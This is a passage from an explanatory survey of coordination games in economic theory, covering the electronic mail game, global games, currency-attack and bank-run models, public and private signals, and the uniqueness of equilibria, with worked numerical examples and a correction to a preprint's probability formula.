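| First sender | Message that failed | Bob's count | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann's first | 0 | 1 |
| Ann | Bob's first | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bob | Ann's first | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bob | Bob's second | 2 | 0.81 |

The likelihoods add up to 3.61, so the probability that Bob's count is lower than Ann's is 1/3.61, or about 28 percent. In general, this probability is 1/(2 − e)² at every count above 0. The contagion argument in the preprint works only if it is above one half. The preprint's formula treats Bob's count as one lower than Ann's whenever he was the first sender, although in that case his count can only be equal to hers or one higher. With e = 0.1, the formula gives about 92 percent.

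The correct probability allows a new equilibrium in which each player takes the risky action whenever their count is at least 1. If Ann's count is 1, Bob joins with probability 72 percent, more than the 2/3 she needs. If her count is higher, he is certain to join. If her count is 0, she thinks the bad state is about 95 percent likely, so she plays safe. The same reasoning shows that a cutoff of 2, 3 or any higher count is also an equilibrium.

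In the original protocol, Ann knew she had started, so Bob's count could never be higher than hers. When neither player knows who started, each must consider that the other's count may be higher. This makes joining more attractive, and it is enough to stop the reasoning by which each player stays out because the other might. The event that both counts are at least 1 is now 0.72-evident without any reports.

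These equilibria exist when 1/(2 − e)² is at most M/(L + M), or equivalently, L ≤ (1 − e)(3 − e)M. This upper limit on L is 2.61M for e = 0.1 and approaches 3M as e falls to zero. If L is above the limit, the contagion argument works and all-safe play is the only equilibrium, given safe play in the bad state. The preprint's uniqueness result therefore holds for every failure rate if L is at least 3M, but not under its weaker assumption that L is greater than M.

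With L = 4 and M = 1, for example, players never take the risky action without the reports. With the reports, the symmetric equilibria exist for error rates of up to about 0.31, so the reports have the effect that Grafenhofer and Kuhle describe. With L = 2, there are several equilibria even without the reports.

Larger groups can also have equilibria with a minimum count without secondary signals. *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (2012) attributes them to differences in the strength of the messages players receive.

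The proofs that the equilibria with reports exist don't use the uniqueness result, so they still hold despite the mistake, but it does change how much can be attributed to the reports. The model has had little outside scrutiny. The economics index RePEc lists three works citing the 2016 article, all by one or both of its authors.

### Which equilibrium is best?

The preprint concludes that efficient equilibria are asymmetric even though all players have signals of the same quality. It proves only that, for a given n of at least 1 and a small enough ψ, the asymmetric equilibrium gives the players a higher total payoff than the symmetric one. The welfare formula for the asymmetric equilibrium omits a factor of e in one term, but correcting it does not change the ranking.

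This is because the asymmetric rule requires only one count to reach n + 1, while the symmetric rule requires both to. But the comparison leaves out n = 0, where the symmetric rule lets each player take the risky action when her count and report are both at least 1. This is also an equilibrium with the usual values, and it does better than any of the asymmetric equilibria in the preprint. The table again covers only good states, with a random first sender.

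| Rule for taking the risky action | Both risky | Exactly one risky | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports: own count at least 1 | 90% | 10% | 1.60 |
| Own count and report both at least 1 | 90% | 1% | 1.78 |
| Asymmetric, n = 1 | 77% | 1.3% | 1.51 |
| Symmetric, n = 1 | 73% | 0.8% | 1.44 |

With L = 2, the best rule with reports produces joint risky play exactly as often as the best rule without them. The reports help mainly by preventing mismatches, in which one player acts alone. A player whose first message failed usually learns from her report that the other player heard nothing, and stays out. With L = 4, however, the reports make risky play possible.

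The asymmetric equilibrium with n = 1 is worse for the players than the best equilibrium without reports. Better information doesn't help them if they settle on a rule that makes them wait too long.

The best equilibrium is symmetric here for a general reason. In a game with strategic complements, one equilibrium has the most risky play, meaning that a player takes the risky action at a signal in this equilibrium if she does so in any other. When the players are in identical positions, swapping their strategies also gives an equilibrium with the most risky play, and since there is only one, it must be symmetric. With the payoffs used here, it is also best for each player, because neither loses when the other switches to the risky action.

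Grafenhofer and Kuhle's own payoffs differ in the bad state, where a player who plays safe earns M if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A player can therefore be worse off when the other takes the risky action. But under the rules in the table nobody takes it in the bad state, so the result of the comparison is the same. The abstract of the 2016 article still reports several equilibria that differ in how players weigh their information, but omits the preprint's statement that the efficient ones are asymmetric.

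### Settling on an equilibrium

All-safe play remains an equilibrium here too, however accurate the reports are, and the model doesn't explain how the players would come to expect anything better. To act, each player needs considerable confidence that the other isn't simply playing safe. Suppose that, under the original protocol, Bob thinks Ann is either playing the equilibrium in which she follows her count or always playing safe. When his count is 1 and his report is 2, he needs a probability of at least 2/3 that she will act. Even if she follows her count, there is an 11 percent chance that it is too low for her to act, so he has to be at least 75 percent confident that she is playing this equilibrium. Ann faces no such doubt about the signals and needs only 67 percent confidence in him.

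The players may also agree to take risks but disagree about who takes which role. Suppose Ann waits for a count of 2, expecting Bob to follow his report, while Bob acts at a count of 1, expecting Ann to follow hers. Bob then acts alone in 9 percent of good states, compared with 0.9 percent in the equilibrium Ann expects. If instead both follow their reports, with Ann requiring a count and report of at least 1 and Bob requiring a report of at least 2, Ann acts alone in about 9 percent of good states.

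In the original protocol, Ann and Bob agree on who should take which role, since both earn more when Bob follows his count. With a random first sender, their interests conflict slightly. In the asymmetric equilibrium with n = 1, only the player who follows the report ever acts alone. That player therefore earns 0.74 in the good state, while the player who follows her own count earns 0.77, so each would prefer that the other follow the report.

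## Global games: noisy private signals about the payoffs

The electronic mail game relies on an unusual exchange of confirmations. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that ordinary measurement error can have the same effect. Each player in their model sees the payoff state with a little private noise. If everyone knew the state, the game would have two equilibria over a wide range of states, but the noise leaves only one.

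### Contagion from both ends

Morris and Shin work through an example from that paper. Two players choose between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky one that pays θ, the payoff state, if the other player also takes it and θ − 1 otherwise. The critical belief is 1 − θ, so it falls as θ rises. Whatever the other player does, the safe action is best when θ is below 0 and the risky action is best when θ is above 1. When θ is between 0 and 1, the players could coordinate on either action if they both knew θ.

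Suppose instead that each player sees a signal x, which is θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and that every value of θ was equally likely beforehand. Her best estimate of θ is then x, and she thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers.

A player with a signal below 0 plays safe, since she expects to lose even if the other player joins her. A player with a signal just above 0 thinks there is nearly a 1/2 chance that the other's signal is below 0, so she plays safe too. In general, suppose we have shown that players are cautious at all signals below k. A player with signal x then expects the risky action to pay at most

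x − Φ((k − x)/(√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second term is the probability that the other player's signal is below k. She plays safe if this is negative, and the signal at which it reaches 0 is the next value of k. With σ = 0.07, k rises from 0 to 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35 and so on. The steps get smaller, but k keeps rising towards 1/2, because a player whose signal is exactly k expects at most k − 1/2.

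The same argument also works downward from the good states. Players take the risky action at signals above 1, then above 0.88, then above 0.80, and this threshold also converges to 1/2. The only strategy left is to take the risky action at signals above 1/2 and the safe action below. Only the first half of this argument applies to the electronic mail game, because that game has no state in which the risky action is best whatever the other player does.

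The risky action also becomes risk dominant at 1/2. Carlsson and van Damme prove the general result that, in two-player games with two actions, players must choose the risk-dominant action as the noise vanishes. The extreme states can be very unlikely, as long as the players consider them possible. *Two player binary global games without dominance solvable states* (2026) relaxes this requirement for some games whose payoffs jump between states, because strategic uncertainty alone can then make an action strictly dominant.

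Both kinds of coordination failure occur. At states between 0 and 1/2, both players would gain from taking the risky action together, but they usually play safe. Near 1/2, their signals often fall on different sides of the cutoff, so only one takes the risky action. With σ = 0.07 and θ = 0.6, each player takes the risky action 92 percent of the time, and their actions differ 14 percent of the time.

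More accurate signals prevent most mismatches but don't make the players more willing to take the risky action. Suppose σ is only 0.011 and both players see 0.4. Each is at least 90 percent sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 90 percent sure that both are this sure, and so on for ten levels, but they still play safe. If p is more than 1/2, it is never common p-belief that θ is above any given level, because a player whose signal is exactly at the edge of a range thinks there is only a 1/2 chance that the other's signal is inside it.

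Morris and Shin report a result of Baliga and Morris that a small change in the payoffs can determine whether players can coordinate by honestly telling each other what they saw. If a player who plays safe is indifferent to the other's taking the risky action, or loses slightly from it, there is an equilibrium in which both report honestly and coordinate efficiently. If she gains even slightly from it, each player wants to encourage the other to take the risky action regardless of what she has seen, and this equilibrium disappears.

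### An attack that needs enough participants

Most applications involve many players. In a model that Morris and Shin developed for currency crises, speculators decide whether to attack a fixed exchange rate. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, use a simple version with a population so large that no single player affects the outcome. Attacking is the risky action. It costs c, between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the attack succeeds. The attack succeeds if the share of players attacking exceeds θ, which now measures the strength of the exchange-rate regime, so a low θ favours the attackers. The critical belief, the probability of success above which attacking is worthwhile, is c.

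If θ is below 0, the regime falls even if nobody attacks, and if θ is 1 or more, it survives even if everyone attacks. In between, everyone attacking and nobody attacking would both be equilibria if players knew θ. Each player instead sees θ plus a normal error with standard deviation σ, and attacks if her signal is below a cutoff x*. As θ rises, fewer players see signals below x*, so there is a critical state θ* below which the attack succeeds.

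At the critical state, the share attacking is exactly θ*:

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.

A player whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent, so she gives success a probability of c:

Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c.

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the two left-hand sides add up to 1, so θ* = 1 − c for any σ. The cutoff signal, x* = 1 − c − σΦ⁻¹(c), does depend on the noise. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021) give this derivation in *Observing Actions in Global Games* as a benchmark for a model in which players also see signals about one another's actions.

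With c = 0.6, the critical state is 0.4:

| State θ | Share attacking, σ = 0.1 | Share attacking, σ = 0.01 | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 77% | 100% | yes |
| 0.38 | 48% | 96% | yes |
| 0.40 | 40% | 40% | borderline |
| 0.42 | 33% | 1% | no |
| 0.50 | 11% | 0% | no |

At every state between 0.4 and 1, a joint attack would succeed and earn each player 0.4, but too few players attack. More precise signals spare some players the cost of a failed attack without making success any more likely at these states. This is a coordination failure for the attackers, though presumably not for the central bank. Angeletos and Werning note that the payoffs of players who stay out don't affect behaviour in this model, but do matter for judging whether the outcome is good.

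### Every rank is equally likely

The precision of the signals does not affect the critical state because it does not affect what the marginal player, whose signal is exactly x*, believes about her position among the others. The players with lower signals are those with lower errors, so their share is the percentile of her error. If all states were equally likely beforehand, her signal gives her no information about her error, so every percentile from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

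Players with signals below x* attack, so the marginal player regards every share of attackers as equally likely. The attack succeeds if this share exceeds the critical state θ*, so the marginal player assigns probability 1 − θ* to success. Setting this probability equal to c gives θ* = 1 − c again. This argument doesn't require normally distributed errors.

Morris and Shin give a rule of thumb for games with many identical players and two actions. A player estimates the state, assumes that every share of others taking the risky action is equally likely, and chooses the best response. This assumption is wrong when the player's signal is away from the cutoff, but it still leads to the equilibrium action. If the prior over states is not uniform, the rule is correct in the limit as the noise vanishes.

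The rule can give surprising results when the safe action improves. In one of Morris and Shin's applications, lenders choose between renewing a loan that pays 1 if a project survives and taking collateral worth κ. The project survives if the share of lenders who pull out is less than θ/10. A lender who considers every share equally likely assigns survival a probability of θ/10, so the lenders renew only if θ is above 10κ.

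Suppose θ has a standard normal prior and the signals are very precise. Without collateral, the project survives half the time and the loan is worth 0.50. With collateral of 0.1, it survives 16 percent of the time and the loan is worth 0.24. The collateral protects each lender if the others pull out, but it also makes them all more willing to pull out.

### Uniqueness without noise

Nobody can observe the distribution of errors in a real currency crisis, so critics of global games have argued that debates about the precision of signals have little meaning. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, respond by describing the players' beliefs directly, without signals or errors. They define a player's rank belief as the probability she gives to her payoff parameter being higher than her opponent's, and show that she has a unique rationalizable action if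 there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated elimination of actions that aren't a best response to any belief about the actions that remain.

Balbus and colleagues prove a version for large populations. In the many-player form of the first example, the payoff from the risky action is the state minus the share of players who play safe. Suppose each player expects half of the others to be no more optimistic than she is. Consider the most optimistic player for whom playing safe is still rationalizable. Everyone more optimistic takes the risky action, so she expects at most half of the players to play safe. If her estimate of the state were above 1/2, the risky action would have a positive expected payoff, and playing safe would not be rational for her. A symmetric argument rules out the risky action at estimates below 1/2.

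The condition doesn't have to hold exactly. If it is common 0.95-belief that players expect a rank between 45 and 55 percent, each player has a unique rationalizable action unless her estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. According to *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2019), rank beliefs in ordinary global games always become uniform as the noise vanishes, which is why players choose the risk-dominant action.

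An earlier draft under the same title, by Morris and Shin (2007), shows that the equilibrium is unique even without uniform ranks, as long as players with better signals don't expect higher ranks. They compare such players to a student who gets a high mark and concludes that the exam was easy and that others probably did even better.

Differences in players' prior beliefs can change their beliefs about whose signal is higher, and therefore their behaviour. Izmalkov and Yildiz (2010) drop the assumption of a common prior and allow some players to be systematically more optimistic than others. In the two-player example, suppose each player always thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other has a higher signal. At the cutoff she expects the other player to join with probability 0.7, so the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If each thinks the chance is only 30 percent, the cutoff rises to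 0.7. These cutoffs stay the same however small the noise is, so players who know the state almost exactly can still behave very differently because of what they think about each other's optimism. Under a common prior they couldn't both hold the 70 percent belief, since two players can't each have the lower signal 70 percent of the time.

### Adding a public signal

Public information can bring back multiple equilibria. Suppose everyone in the attack model also sees a public signal z, which equals θ plus a normal error with standard deviation σz. The errors in the private signals have standard deviation σx. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so the private signals have precision αx = 1/σx² and the public signal has precision αz = 1/σz².

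The share attacking still has to equal θ* at the critical state, which gives

x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√αx.

But a player's estimate of the state is now an average of her two signals, weighted by their precision. The marginal player is indifferent if

Φ(√(αx + αz) × [θ* − (αx x* + αz z)/(αx + αz)]) = c.

Substituting for x* and rearranging gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (αz/√αx) θ* = √(1 + αz/αx) Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − (αz/√αx) z.

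The right-hand side doesn't depend on θ*. The equation therefore has exactly one solution if the left-hand side always rises with θ*. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is lowest at θ* = 1/2, where it is √(2π), or about 2.51. Angeletos and Werning conclude that the equilibrium is unique for every public signal if and only if

αz/√αx ≤ √(2π), or equivalently σx ≤ 2.51 σz².

Private signals therefore have to become more precise much faster than public ones. If the public error halves, the private error must fall to a quarter of its size to stay at the limit.

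For example, let c = 0.6, z = 0.4 and σx = σz = 0.2. The game then has three equilibria, with critical states of about 0.01, 0.44 and 0.996. In the third, the attack succeeds at nearly every state where success is possible. If σx falls to 0.05, the only critical state is 0.39, close to the value of 0.4 without a public signal.

The public signal has this effect because it changes players' rank beliefs. A player whose private signal is much more encouraging than the public one suspects that the error in her signal was unusually favourable and that most others received less encouraging ones, so she no longer considers every rank equally likely. Very precise private signals weaken this inference, because she then relies on her own signal and learns little about its error from the public one.

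When the equilibrium is unique, the public signal can still influence what players do even if they hardly use it to estimate the state. Morris and Shin let both kinds of error vanish in the first example while the equilibrium remains unique. If σx is always 2σz² and the public signal is 1/3, players take the risky action only at states above about 0.7. Their estimates depend almost entirely on their private signals, but each expects the others' signals to be slightly worse than her own. (Their survey gives the figure of 0.7 for σx = σz², but their formula then gives 0.57.)

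They also cite a test by Chwe, who studied the price of advertising during the Super Bowl. Advertisers pay more per viewer for this large audience, and Chwe attributes the premium to viewers knowing that many others have seen the same advertisement. As this explanation predicts, the advertisers who pay it sell products that people want more if others buy them, such as computers and beer, and not products such as batteries.

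The condition for uniqueness assumes that the precision of public information doesn't depend on the precision of private information. If the public signal is a market price, more precise private signals also make the price more informative, and there can be several equilibria no matter how small the errors in the private signals are.

### Weinstein and Yildiz's objection

A global game replaces common knowledge of the payoffs with one particular kind of uncertainty. Weinstein and Yildiz showed in 2007 that other small uncertainties can lead to any outcome that was already rationalizable. Penta (2013) summarises their result in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*. If a player has several rationalizable actions, each of them is the only rationalizable action under some arbitrarily close set of beliefs. Beliefs are close here if they agree at many levels,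 even if they differ completely at higher ones.

The game of Ann and Bob, with its critical belief of 2/3, shows how this can happen. Suppose there is also an excellent state, in which the risky action pays 1 whatever the other player does. Ann is certain that the state is good, certain that Bob is certain of this, and so on for 99 levels, but at the hundredth level the belief is that the state is excellent. A player with that belief would take the risky action. A player who was certain that the state was good and expected to face such a player would also take it. Repeating this argument down to the first level shows that the risky action is Ann's only rational choice. If the first 99 levels stay the same but the belief at the hundredth is that the state is bad, her only rational choice is the safe action.

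This makes it hard to justify an equilibrium just because a small amount of noise selects it. Yildiz similarly argues in a related paper that small doubts can nearly always produce a unique prediction, but the choice of doubts determines which one. He suggests using the full set of rationalizable actions to find out which predictions hold whatever the doubts. In Ann and Bob's game in the good state, that set includes both actions, so it rules out neither.

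The objection matters because economists use these models to advise on policy. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, recommend global games for evaluating liquidity support, disclosure rules and capital surcharges for banks, because these games have a unique equilibrium with testable predictions. If those predictions depend on the form of the noise, the advice may too.

One reply is that the beliefs in the example are much stranger than those in a global game. Ann and Bob are each certain that the other is one step closer to believing in the excellent state. In a global game with little noise, each player thinks the other is about equally likely to be more or less optimistic than she is. Morris and Shin argue that the equilibrium is unique because players believe they are typical in this way, not because they literally measure the state with error. This argument narrows down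 which doubts matter, but whether people consider themselves typical is an empirical question.

### Robustness to incomplete information

In 1997, Kajii and Morris called an equilibrium of a game with known payoffs robust to incomplete information if the game still has an equilibrium in which the players almost always act as before when private information and unusual payoffs are added. These additions can take any form, as long as the players share a common prior and the usual payoffs remain very likely.

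A game can fail this test even if it has only one Nash equilibrium. But Morris and Shin report a simple sufficient condition for passing it. Each player is willing to follow the equilibrium if she thinks the others are likely enough to follow it, and the condition uses the lowest probability that is enough for her. If these probabilities, one for each player, add up to no more than 1, the equilibrium is robust.

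In the good state, Ann and Bob will each play safe if they are at least 1/3 sure that the other will. These probabilities add up to 2/3, so both playing safe is robust. For the risky action, they add up to 4/3. The electronic mail game shows that joint risky play can fail to be robust, because a bad state with a probability of only 1 percent can eliminate it.

The common prior makes beliefs like Ann's in the example above rare. Suppose the payoffs are unusual with probability 1 percent and players know their own payoffs. Then, whatever private information the players have, Kajii and Morris's bound on common belief implies that there is an equilibrium in which both play safe at least 98 percent of the time. Beliefs that make the risky action the only rational choice can therefore arise at most 2 percent of the time.

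This gives risk dominance some support beyond one model of noise, at least for players who share a common prior. It doesn't refute Weinstein and Yildiz, who consider a single player's beliefs when she acts, however unlikely those beliefs were beforehand.

The support extends to games with many identical players and two actions, where it is robust for everyone to take the action that is best if the share of others who join is equally likely to be anything from none to all. For two-action games with strategic complements in general, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) found a condition that is necessary and sufficient for robustness in all but exceptional cases.

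### More than two actions

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) prove that vanishing noise leaves a single equilibrium in games with strategic complements and any number of players and actions. But which equilibrium survives can depend on the distribution of the errors. Morris and Shin mention a two-player game with four actions in which it does. The equilibrium can also depend on the errors in games with two actions if the players differ. For example, in a currency crisis with one large speculator and many small ones, the outcome depends on which of them are better informed.

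Frankel and colleagues assume that the payoffs depend on a single number, and that higher values always favour higher actions. Veiel (2025) allows noise in several dimensions and finds that the equilibrium may not be unique. Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, describes the obstacle to uniqueness, called a better response cycle. Two players take turns changing their actions, each change strictly benefits the player who makes it, and they eventually return to where they started. Contagion can then go round the cycle without settling on one outcome. Veiel proves that, for a class of two-player games with strategic complements, vanishing noise leaves a unique equilibrium exactly when no such cycle satisfies a risk-dominance condition.

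Golden shows that a common type of payoff, called rank-one, rules out all such cycles. Payoffs are rank-one if each player's payoff is the product of a number that depends only on her own action and a number that depends only on the other player's. For example, Ann might choose how many units to invest and earn a return per unit that depends only on how much Bob invests. Ann and Bob's game in the good state has this form, with investments of 0 or 1 and a return of 1 or −2.

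In such a game, Ann gains by investing more if Bob's investment is high enough to make her return positive, and by investing less if her return is negative. The same is true for Bob. Once both returns are positive, both investments can only rise, and once both are negative, they can only fall. If Ann's return is negative and Bob's is positive, her investment falls and his rises until one return changes sign, after which both investments move in the same direction. The investments therefore never cycle back to an earlier position.

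Golden also proves that a cycle in a two-player game with strategic complements must have at least six steps, which requires at least three actions for each player. Cycles therefore can't occur in two-action games of this kind, such as Carlsson and van Damme's example. With three actions, they can occur once the payoffs are a sum of two such products instead of one, but not if the payoffs are close enough to rank one.

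Unlike these results about cycles, Golden's conclusion that rank-one games have a unique equilibrium as the noise vanishes depends on Veiel's theorem, which comes from an unpublished working paper.

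## Private signals about what others are doing or preparing

Players in a global game have to infer one another's actions from their own evidence about the payoffs. Depositors outside a shaky bank can see the queue, which is more direct evidence of what others are doing.

A signal about Bob's action is about what Ann most wants to know, but she needs to know his strategy to infer his information from it. With a secondary signal, such as a report of his count in the electronic mail game, she learns about his information and needs his strategy to predict his action. For example, if Bob attacks a currency only when his own signal is below some cutoff, Ann learns from seeing him attack that his signal was below it. If he would attack whatever he had seen, she learns nothing about the payoffs.

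Observed actions also create feedback. In a crowd where everyone watches everyone else, each person who joins changes what the others see, and so may change what they do. Ann's report of Bob's count, by contrast, doesn't change the count.

### A crowd that watches itself

Grafenhofer and Kuhle study this feedback in the attack model, in which attacking costs c and pays 1 if the share of players attacking, A, exceeds the regime's strength, θ. When each player sees only a noisy private signal of θ, the attack succeeds exactly when θ is below 1 − c.

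More accurate evidence about θ doesn't help those players to predict the size of the attack. If everyone attacks at signals below x*, then A = Φ((x* − θ)/σ), and a player's own signal x satisfies

(x* − x)/σ = Φ⁻¹(A) − ε,

where ε is her error measured in standard deviations. In effect she observes the attack, on the scale Φ⁻¹(A), with an error whose standard deviation is 1 however small σ is.

Suppose instead that each player privately sees the net size of the attack, A − θ, plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. She attacks if this signal is above a cutoff z*. The share attacking must then satisfy

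A = Φ((A − θ − z*)/σ).

A appears on both sides because the players respond to an attack that consists of their own responses. When A rises slightly, the right side rises by φ/σ times as much, where φ is the standard normal density. Each extra attacker therefore draws in φ/σ new attackers, which is at most about 0.40/σ because φ never exceeds 1/√(2π).

If σ is above 0.40, each extra attacker always draws in less than one more, so only one value of A solves the equation. If σ is below 0.40, the right side is steeper than the left over some range, and in some states three values of A solve the equation. This threshold corresponds to a precision, 1/σ², of 2π, and Grafenhofer and Kuhle prove that there are several equilibria whenever the precision is higher.

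When σ is above 0.40, there is only one equilibrium cutoff. With c = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, the attack succeeds at states below about 0.31. As the noise grows, this critical state approaches 0.4, its value when players don't observe the attack at all. When σ is only just below 0.40, the equilibria differ very little. They spread out as the signals improve, and with σ = 0.1 the critical state can be almost anything between 0 and 1:

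| Critical state | Cutoff signal z* | Net size just below the critical state | Net size just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.304 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.104 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.296 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

In each equilibrium, practically everyone attacks below the critical state and practically nobody does above it. The net size therefore drops by 1 at the critical state, leaving a gap, and the cutoff lies about five standard deviations from either side of it. In the third equilibrium, a player who sees −0.2 joins the attack, even though her signal, taken at face value, suggests that the attack is too small. She knows that the net size would be −0.8 or lower if nobody were attacking, so she concludes that the attack is under way and her signal is unusually low.

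This reverses the usual effect of precise private information in a global game. A signal about the attack is also evidence about θ, which by itself would favour a single equilibrium, but Grafenhofer and Kuhle find that the signal matters more because it directly helps players predict what the others will do. When σ is 0.1, the players almost never choose mismatched actions, yet they can still settle on a critical state near 0 and forgo nearly every attack that would have succeeded.

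### Separate signals about the state and the attack

A depositor may have separate information about the bank's reserves and about the length of the queue. Grafenhofer and Kuhle also give each player two private signals, one about θ and one about A, each with its own error.

In the simplest case, the error in the signal about the attack is always smaller than 1/2. Each critical state t between 0 and 1 then gives a different equilibrium, in which everyone attacks when θ is below t and nobody attacks when it is above t. If everyone attacks, A is 1 and every player's signal about it is above 1/2, and if nobody attacks, A is 0 and every signal is below 1/2. Each player therefore knows for certain whether the others are attacking, and she does best to do the same. Coordination is perfect, and nobody uses the signal about θ.

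Normally distributed errors are unbounded, so a few players will always get signals of a large attack when there is none, or the reverse. This rules out perfect coordination but not multiple equilibria. Grafenhofer and Kuhle start by assuming that most players attack below t and few attack above it, then repeatedly compute the best response to the previous step's behavior. They show that the share attacking stays high below t and low above it at every step if the signals about the attack are precise enough.

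Their conditions hold with c = 0.6 if the standard deviation of the error in these signals is 0.1. For every t from 0.3 to 0.7, there is then an equilibrium in which at least 80 percent of players attack when θ is below t and at most 20 percent attack when it is above t. The proof uses these shares as bounds, and the actual shares can be more extreme. The result holds no matter how accurately the players observe θ, so better evidence about the payoffs doesn't restore a single equilibrium.

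An authority that fears a run or an uprising would want people to see less of what others are doing. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* gives curfews and social media shutdowns as examples, and suggests that large bank lobbies serve the same purpose by keeping queues off the street. Organisers of a joint project would want people to see more, so they can hold a test vote or collect non-binding letters of intent before a binding decision.

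### Prices and public news about the attack

Angeletos and Werning show how a publicly visible market price can bring back several equilibria. In their main model, players trade an asset worth θ before they decide whether to attack. Each has a private signal of θ with error σx. When these signals are more precise, players take larger positions based on them, so the price depends more on θ and less on random changes in the asset's supply.

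Suppose traders have risk aversion γ, their private signals have errors with standard deviation σx, and the supply varies randomly with standard deviation s. Total demand at price p is then (θ − p)/(γσx²). Setting demand equal to supply gives a price equal to θ plus an error with standard deviation γsσx². Halving the private error therefore reduces the error in the price to a quarter, which is the opposite of what a single equilibrium requires.

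Substituting the price error into the earlier condition for uniqueness, σx ≤ 2.51σz², gives several equilibria whenever

s²σx³ < 1/(γ²√(2π)).

With γ and s both equal to 1, this means a private error below about 0.74. Angeletos and Werning also consider an asset whose value includes a random component that nobody can predict. Traders then limit their positions however much they know about θ, so the price never becomes very accurate, and there is again a single equilibrium once the private signals are precise enough.

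The asset may instead be worth more when fewer players attack, as a claim on the currency would be. A high price then discourages attacks, which raises the asset's value and may justify the price. Several prices can clear the market in this case, each with a different size of attack.

Players may also see public news about the attack itself. Angeletos and Werning give everyone the same signal, Φ⁻¹(A) plus an error with standard deviation s. Because Φ⁻¹(A) equals (x* − θ)/σx, this amounts to a public signal about θ whose error has standard deviation sσx. There are several equilibria if s²σx is below 1/√(2π), again about 0.40. Public information could also come from a talk show where N randomly chosen people announce their private signals. The error in the average of these signals has standard deviation σx/√N, so there are several equilibria if σx is below about 0.40N.

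Grafenhofer and Kuhle's players have much less information in common than the players in these models. Each observes the attack with her own error and doesn't know what anyone else saw. The paper shows that several equilibria can exist without shared news if each player observes the attack precisely enough.

### Learning from earlier moves

Watching others has a different effect once they have made an irreversible choice. *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta, 2001) studies investors who can invest in a risky project early, late or not at all. The project succeeds if enough people invest in total, and the number needed is lower when the state is better. Late investors earn less, but they see a noisy private signal of how many invested early.

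When the noise is small, the game has only one equilibrium in which players invest at signals above a cutoff. Early investors can't respond to the late investors who observe them, so the game lacks the feedback that sustains several equilibria in a crowd. A late investor treats the number of early investors only as further evidence about the state.

Even so, Dasgupta finds that as the noise vanishes, the project succeeds at more states when investors can choose their timing than when all of them must invest at the first date. Assigning investors to the two dates in advance almost never does as well as letting them choose, because it makes no use of some investors' preference for going early. It does worse even than having everyone invest at the first date. An intermediate cost of delay is best, because too few people invest early when the cost is low and too few follow when it is high. The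 published article, *Coordination and delay in global games* (Dasgupta 2007), also analyses the delay of irreversible decisions.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, reach a different conclusion for players who can attack repeatedly and who all know when the regime has survived an attack. The first period has a single equilibrium, in which the attack succeeds if the state θ is below a critical value. If the regime survives, it becomes common knowledge that θ is above that value.

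Knowing that the regime survived an attack rules out the states in which it would fall even if nobody attacked. Contagion from those states had forced players with low signals to attack. Without it, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. But the players also keep receiving new private information. If they initially thought the regime was strong, this information can eventually outweigh the discouraging news of its survival and make a second attack possible. The number and timing of attacks are then indeterminate, and periods in which no attack is possible alternate with periods in which one may or may not happen.

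Grafenhofer and Kuhle say that precise private information ensures a unique equilibrium in all these models. This is true of Dasgupta's model but not of the main model of Angeletos and colleagues, where the regime's survival is public. In one extension of that model, unobserved shocks affect the regime's strength, so survival no longer proves that θ is above a given level. Sufficiently precise private signals then leave a unique equilibrium in the second period.

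### Can players see an action before anyone takes it?

In the models where observing actions produces several equilibria, players choose simultaneously but also see something of one another's choices. Taken literally, this is impossible, because an action has to happen before anyone can see it.

Angeletos and Werning accept that their model conflicts with standard game theory if read this way, and describe it as a shortcut. They also develop a version with proper timing, in which some players attack early and the rest see a noisy public signal of what the early players did. This version gives similar results and approaches the simultaneous model as the size of the early group shrinks to zero.

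Grafenhofer and Kuhle reply that their equilibria are steady states of a crowd that forms before the binding decision. Depositors gather outside the bank before it opens, and they can freely join or leave the queue. In a steady state, nobody wants to join or leave after seeing how long the queue is. When the bank opens, those in the queue withdraw their money.

Suppose that σ = 0.1, the cutoff is −0.296, θ is 0.5, and the queue is empty at first. About 2 percent of depositors get a signal above the cutoff by chance and join. Others then see a slightly longer queue. If everyone gets a fresh signal each round and applies the same cutoff, the queue grows to 9 percent of depositors after six rounds, about half after nine, and nearly all after ten.

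If θ is 0.6, however, the outcome depends on the queue's initial size. The queue shrinks to almost nothing if fewer than 23 percent have joined at the start, and grows to include everyone if more have. In the equilibrium with a critical state of 0.8, everyone should attack when θ is 0.6, but a queue that starts empty never grows to that size. The steady-state interpretation therefore explains how players can respond to actions they see, but not how the crowd reaches one steady state instead of another.

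### Preparing to act

People usually have to prepare before they act, and others can often see the preparations. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, uses this to let players learn about actions that nobody has yet taken. He cites Angeletos and Werning for the view that it is naive to assume players can observe simultaneous actions. But the remark is a quotation from Minelli and Polemarchakis in a footnote. They instead consider it naive to take simultaneous moves so literally that players learn nothing from what the others are doing.

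Kuhle's model is a stag hunt. Suppose Ann's payoffs are as follows, and Bob's are the same with the roles reversed:

| Ann's action | Bob risky | Bob safe |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5 | 1 |
| Safe | 4 | 3 |

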